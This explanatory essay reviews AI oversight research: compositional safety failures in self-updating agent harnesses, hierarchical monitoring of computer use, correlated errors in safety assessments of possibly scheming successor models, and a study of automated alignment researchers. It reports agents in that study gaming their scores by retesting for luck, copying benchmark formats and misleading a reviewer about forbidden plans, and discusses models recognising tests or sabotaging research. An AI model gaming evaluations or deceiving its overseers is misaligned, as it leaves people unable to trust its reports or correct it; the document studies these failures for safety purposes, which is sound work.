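*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of actual failures, which the 18.2% and 42.6% figures don't measure. An agent's harness is everything around the language model that shapes what it can do, including its stored memories, instructions and tools. Some agents now update their own harnesses as they learn from past tasks, and a developer might test each update before keeping it.

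Their example is a bank account that only members of a certain group may use. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds the account to the agent's memory. The first gives Bob permission and the second makes the account available, so he can use it only after both updates, although neither was meant to give him access.

To look for such failures, the researchers used existing methods to generate updates for an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B, with no attacker involved. They paired updates to different parts of the harness and, for each pair, gave the agent the same request with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent behaved safely in the first three cases and could still do its job with either update alone. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of its actions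 showed that the combination was responsible.

They tested groups of three updates in the same way, using eight versions of each request. The agent had to pass all seven versions that left out at least one update.

| Benchmark | Pairs kept | Failures | Groups of three kept | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to analyse | |
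| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Checking updates in pairs would have missed the 18 failures in groups of three. A developer could have tested each update in one of these groups alone and with each of the other two, found nothing wrong, and still ended up with an unsafe agent.

These percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents fail, which Zhang and colleagues say was not their aim. The AgentDojo tests used 60 variants of a single banking request, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures may be a few underlying faults repeated many times. Agent Security Bench was much broader, with 47 tasks in ten kinds of job, and had a much lower failure rate. Even there, the researchers chose the new tool for each job and picked tools that could take consequential actions.

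Chance may also explain some of the failures, since Zhang and colleagues do not report running each version more than once. If an agent with a new tool misused it in 1.5% of runs, whatever other updates it had, it would usually pass the checks on single updates and then fail in about 1.5% of the pairs that were kept. That is the rate they found on Agent Security Bench. They did check the agent's actions for evidence that the combination caused the failures, which makes chance less likely, but repeated runs would give a much firmer answer.

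Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten versions each of its memories, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from at least two of the three. With 100 versions of each, there are more than a million. An existing method that re-tests the whole harness after every update reduced the AgentDojo failures from 22 to six. It missed some because a test reveals a bad combination only if it happens to use that combination.

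Zhang and colleagues' method records which parts of the harness might interact. When all the parts of a recorded combination are involved, it checks the agent's next action before the action takes effect. This left two failures on AgentDojo, none on Agent-SafetyBench and one on Agent Security Bench, while checking only 20% to 34% of actions. Checking every action left one failure across all three benchmarks, but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task, compared with 20 to 33 seconds for their method. On these tests, looking at the parts together as the agent used them worked much better than approving them separately, without anyone having to examine every possible combination.

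### Whether developers use it

Many developers split work among AI agents to get it done, as in the subagent systems that Yuan and colleagues compared, but it is much harder to find one that splits work so that people can oversee it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield report that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. No later report of such use seems to have appeared by early December, though labs may use methods they haven't made public.

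The answer also depends on what counts as splitting a task for safe oversight. OpenAI's automatic code reviewer helps people oversee more code than they could read, but reviewing a change is not the same as splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. Ought's Elicit is a product designed around decomposition, but it is meant to help people with research, not to establish that a powerful AI system is safe.

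Finer splitting can also hide a harmful purpose from an overseer who sees only the parts. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in systems made of several agents. Anthropic faced a related problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The two requests look much alike, so a filter that judges each request separately can't tell them apart.

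*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's response, the closest documented case of decomposition-based oversight in production. A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It then reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually all from one user, and reports the overall pattern, citing typical examples. If the report suggests a breach of the rules, a person reads the examples and a random selection of the user's other requests.

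The method resembles OpenAI's book summaries, and Anthropic tested the lowest-level summaries in a similar way, by having staff compare them with the originals. Staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns harder to evaluate because they contain more inference. People return to the original requests only after a report raises a concern, so they won't look for a harmful pattern if the summaries omit it because each instance seems too minor to mention, a weakness the book summaries shared.

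This system is also easier to build than the proposals for scalable oversight in one important respect, because people don't have to judge work that is beyond them. It monitors for misuse by customers, and a trained person who reads the original requests can usually recognise spam or fraud. Anthropic's system therefore shows that decomposition can help people find what they need to read when there is far more material than they could get through, but it offers little evidence about the judgement threshold.

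Google DeepMind's alignment team has plans closer to the original proposals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about training AI systems on feedback from other AI systems, says that a single attempt at a task can now be millions of tokens long, too long for people to judge quickly. The team expects today's models to judge the next generation's work during training, and wants to use debate to keep those judgements accurate.

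*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to tell which oversight method would suit agents in production. It describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. Rewarding individual steps has more experimental support, but most of it comes from mathematics and programming, where steps often have checkable answers. An agent that spends a week organising a conference takes many steps that don't.

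## The case of AI systems doing alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is the most developed real case of a dangerous task that people hope to divide. Here too, only some of the steps have checkable answers. AI companies increasingly want AI systems to do this research, and a wrong result could lead a company to release a system that works against people.

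frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, describes using AI to speed up safety research as the labs' main alignment strategy. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith says he wants AI systems that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that learning to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of work, and that people may have little time for it. If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable while safety research has to wait for a few human experts, safety will fall behind. He expects AI alignment researchers to be easier to build than an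 aligned superintelligence, and to help with the rest of the work.

### Which parts have clear tests

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a score measures success, as when researchers try to reduce how often a model flatters its users. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can show they were wrong. In conceptual research, people can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy and, within alignment, describing threats, setting overall strategy and writing safety cases.

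He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, because people have a good record of evaluating work in physics and biology. He worries more about conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist. He calls a question conceptual if no experiment can help answer it before people need the answer. Some questions about deception and scalable oversight used to be conceptual but became testable as models improved.

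Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, also separates empirical from conceptual research, but he counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual. Today this is often the hardest part of an empirical project. He separates it because AI systems could automate the rest of the empirical work without automating this part. His third category is direct alignment work, which tries to make a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He compares direct alignment work to engineering and empirical alignment research to science.

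Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model will lie when it has something to gain. The table applies these distinctions to the work involved.

| Part of the work | How people can tell whether it is right |
|---|---|
| Write and run a test that somebody has specified | The code works and others get the same result |
| Train the model to do better on the test | The score improves |
| Decide what the test should measure | Mostly by argument |
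| Judge whether the result will hold when the stakes are high | Mostly by argument, until the stakes are high |
| Combine this with other evidence and decide whether to release the model | Mostly by argument, until after the release |

Splitting the work lets a company give the first two jobs to AI systems and keep its own researchers for the others. But Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out that even work with an apparently clear test requires many small judgements. An AI that searches another model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, set up a situation that might bring them out, interpret what the model does, and decide how to present it. People who later judge the experiment depend on all these choices.

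### Each model helps to approve the next

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which one generation of AI, Agent N, works with people to study the next, Agent N+1. Their work ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Like recursive reward modelling, the plan relies on each agent to help supervise its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time.

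Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even with honest, capable agents, because they could produce an assessment that looks convincing and is badly wrong. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but they set both possibilities aside. Researchers who found no solution would at least know that they had failed, whereas those with a mistaken assessment would release the model believing that they had succeeded.

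Alignment is hard to measure because researchers can't safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to study substitutes instead, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and smaller models deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the real system.

Scientists have often made such judgements badly. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although the evidence for it was poor. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for a correction as physicists did. Bowkis and colleagues are therefore less optimistic than Carlsmith, who expects people to evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they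 evaluate physics.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research might be worse, mainly because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise eight of them. Training on the reviewers' feedback might remove those eight. The research would then contain fewer kinds of mistake, but the reviewers would miss all of them.

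AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer can fix this in seconds but may not think to check the file name. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could recognize a test from details that no reviewer would check.

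AI systems can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and later work may rest on ideas that people can't follow. Agents may eventually design the metrics that other agents try to improve. A flaw in one metric would then affect every study that used it.

Much of this is prediction. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. They give reasons to expect this to change, but they do not measure how quickly reviewers are losing the ability to find mistakes or whether better tools could offset that loss.

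### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even if no individual paper contains an error beyond its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Together, the papers seem to show that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. If this theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

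Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the errors all come from the shared assumption, the papers are either all right or all wrong, so the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten. Each paper is equally reliable in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell the cases apart by measuring each paper's reliability separately.

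The difference has a large effect on what the company should believe. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that Agent N+1 is scheming. If the agent isn't scheming, every paper will be reassuring. If it is, each paper has a 10% chance of being reassuring anyway. After ten reassuring papers with independent errors, the probability of scheming is about one in 40 billion. If the errors are completely shared, it is

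(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

The company would have reached the same 2.4% after reading only one of the papers.

A small chance of a shared error can matter more than all the separate errors. Suppose each of the ten papers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, but there is also a 1% chance that the theory behind them is false, which would make them all wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is then about 1%, and ten more papers based on the same theory would not reduce it. Adding one paper that doesn't use the theory, with its own independent 10% error rate, would reduce the chance that every paper is wrong to about 0.1%. An agent that can write a thousand papers is therefore much less useful here than one that can find a different way to investigate the question.

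Some shared errors are easy to anticipate, such as those in two papers that use the same technique. Others come from the agents' common training, or from blind spots that many human reviewers have. Bowkis and colleagues add that errors can be correlated across a group of papers even when they aren't correlated between any two of them. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes for three papers: only the first is wrong, only the second is, only the third is, or all three are. Each paper is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

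The connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't do so would become unreliable at once.

### Splitting up the safety assessment

Decomposition would let people judge one paper or one experiment at a time, but Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that some of the parts are still hard to judge. For example, an overseer might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Existing protocols assume that a person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly, and a wrong answer to this one could undermine any assessment that cites the experiment.

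The other obstacle is recomposition. The answers to the subquestions are probabilities, and combining them correctly requires knowing how their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine them. The original form of debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument. Prover-estimator debate does use probabilities, but it requires conclusions that survive small errors, as they can when they rest on plenty of independent evidence.

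Even so, they consider splitting useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the parts may have to be much easier. Suppose people judge a whole assessment correctly 60% of the time and each part correctly 90% of the time. If the answer is right only when every part is right, and the errors are independent, three parts give a 73% chance of a correct answer. Five parts give 59%, slightly worse than judging the whole. If the errors always occur together, the chance stays at 90% however many parts there are. A developer therefore has to know how the errors are related to tell whether splitting has helped.

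Carlsmith has doubts about decomposition too. He thinks a huge team of people hired online for small tasks would struggle to evaluate new string theory research, even with the work divided into many subtasks. But he also stresses that, for now, overseers only have to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman work.

He suggests that people should also look at how the work came about. Readers trust a physics textbook partly because they know professors wrote it and were probably trying to get it right. They have less of this kind of evidence about an AI. Researchers could get more by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't, or by examining what happens inside the model.

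There is little direct evidence on whether splitting helps people or models review AI safety research. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) compared many AI agents making narrow checks in parallel with a single judge, on research that somebody may have sabotaged. The agents scored about 0.09 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the difference was within noise.

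Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to make recomposition easier. An agent could select a few important papers for people to combine, but they would then have to trust its selection. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but this helps only with connections they have noticed.

A more unusual idea is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture the same findings. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and the studies would score higher the more accurate its predictions were. People would have much less to check. But if all the original papers relied on the same false theory, new studies that reproduced their conclusions perfectly would score well and still be wrong.

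Developers could also train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But developers would need a reliable way to judge the new tests to find out whether it had.

Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on problems with known answers. Researchers could measure how well agents predict sets of correlated events, or ask non-experts to reproduce a finished research project that the agents have never seen. Carlsmith hopes that automated researchers could run many such experiments. They would start with the empirical work that people can evaluate, and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

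### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI systems can already do some of that empirical work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* introduced a project on using language models to improve scalable oversight. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery, revealing private information and claiming more certainty than they have.

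They chose behaviours that public benchmarks can measure, partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that automated research is safer here because a benchmark measures whether a correction works, so a mistaken human judgement can't lead to a bad correction being accepted.

For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read earlier research and the results the other agents had posted, then proposed a training method in a short paper.
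2. Another copy of Claude checked that the agent's code matched the paper and followed the rules. For example, agents could not use benchmark data or train the model to imitate a stronger one.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program tested the model and posted its score, and the agent tried again.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training has closed. For a benchmark with a maximum score of 1,

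share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined results from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method scores zero overall if it makes no improvement on just one benchmark. This way of recombining results is stricter than adding up marks, as Mai and colleagues' planner does, because a sum lets good work on some parts make up for bad work on others.

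The agents found improvements for all ten behaviours. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every behaviour, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which is a good reason to use several measures.

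The methods weakened the models in ways that the headline results don't show. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were small enough that a loss of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. All ten reported models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check rules out a collapse, as the researchers say, but it doesn't show that the models stayed as capable as before.

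### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each person.

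The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. People had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The best automated score was also picked from about 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random variation would typically put the highest score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

In the deception results, the size of Claude's advantage depends on which human proposals it is compared with. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while human proposals closed only 20%. But the human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

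In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All of the agents began by reading human research, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. In the work on flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used a single published technique. The agents were very good at refining known approaches, but variations on one technique share its assumptions.

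Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this automates much of the empirical research but leaves people with the conceptual job of deciding what to measure.

### What a good score leaves out

A monitor built on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, found that they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent retested a model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, an agent copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating.

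Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude's written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts. This reassurance will weaken if models write down less of their reasoning. Errors may also be correlated, because Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed them, looked for cheating, and both ran and judged the simulated conversations. The scoring rules of some benchmarks provide a more independent check.

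The part of the study closest to Bowkis and colleagues' plan used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best method used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. The result is impressive, but the stronger model was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 to the weaker one's 156 on an index of general ability. The 65% was also measured on the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

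A company that wanted to release such a model would still have to decide what its scores mean. Suppose the model does well on tests of all ten behaviours, but every test assumes that it behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested. If that assumption is false, all ten results could be misleading for the same reason, like the ten papers. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested. This stops the training from making the problem worse, but it doesn't show how much the model's awareness already affected its scores.

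Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. No benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has discovered, or one that seemed too minor to measure in weaker models. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes of training. The study is strong evidence that AI systems can improve a safety score that people have chosen well, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions that can't be made using any such score.

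### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

In August 2026, eight years after his critique of amplification, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving helped invent debate as an AI safety method and is one of Bowkis's co-authors. They began by naming beliefs they expected each other to reject, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

Yudkowsky began the discussion with superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems that are more capable than people. He called it "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed what Irving's new organisation, Resolution, could achieve, and after that scalable oversight in depth.

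Irving disagrees, but not because he thinks existing methods are good enough. He and Bowkis argue in their paper that these methods can't yet combine the evidence for a safety assessment. In an online comment, Irving said that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. When 80,000 Hours asked him when to slow down AI development, he answered "now". He seems to regard the problem as urgent and unsolved, but solvable.

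Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a better protocol would not be enough to refute it. A company would also need to have time to use the protocol and be willing to delay a model if the result was bad. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but he considers a shortage of time, staff or computing power an extremely serious threat to the plan. He offers no clever solution, saying only that people will have to do the work and slow the development of more capable AI enough to make time for it.
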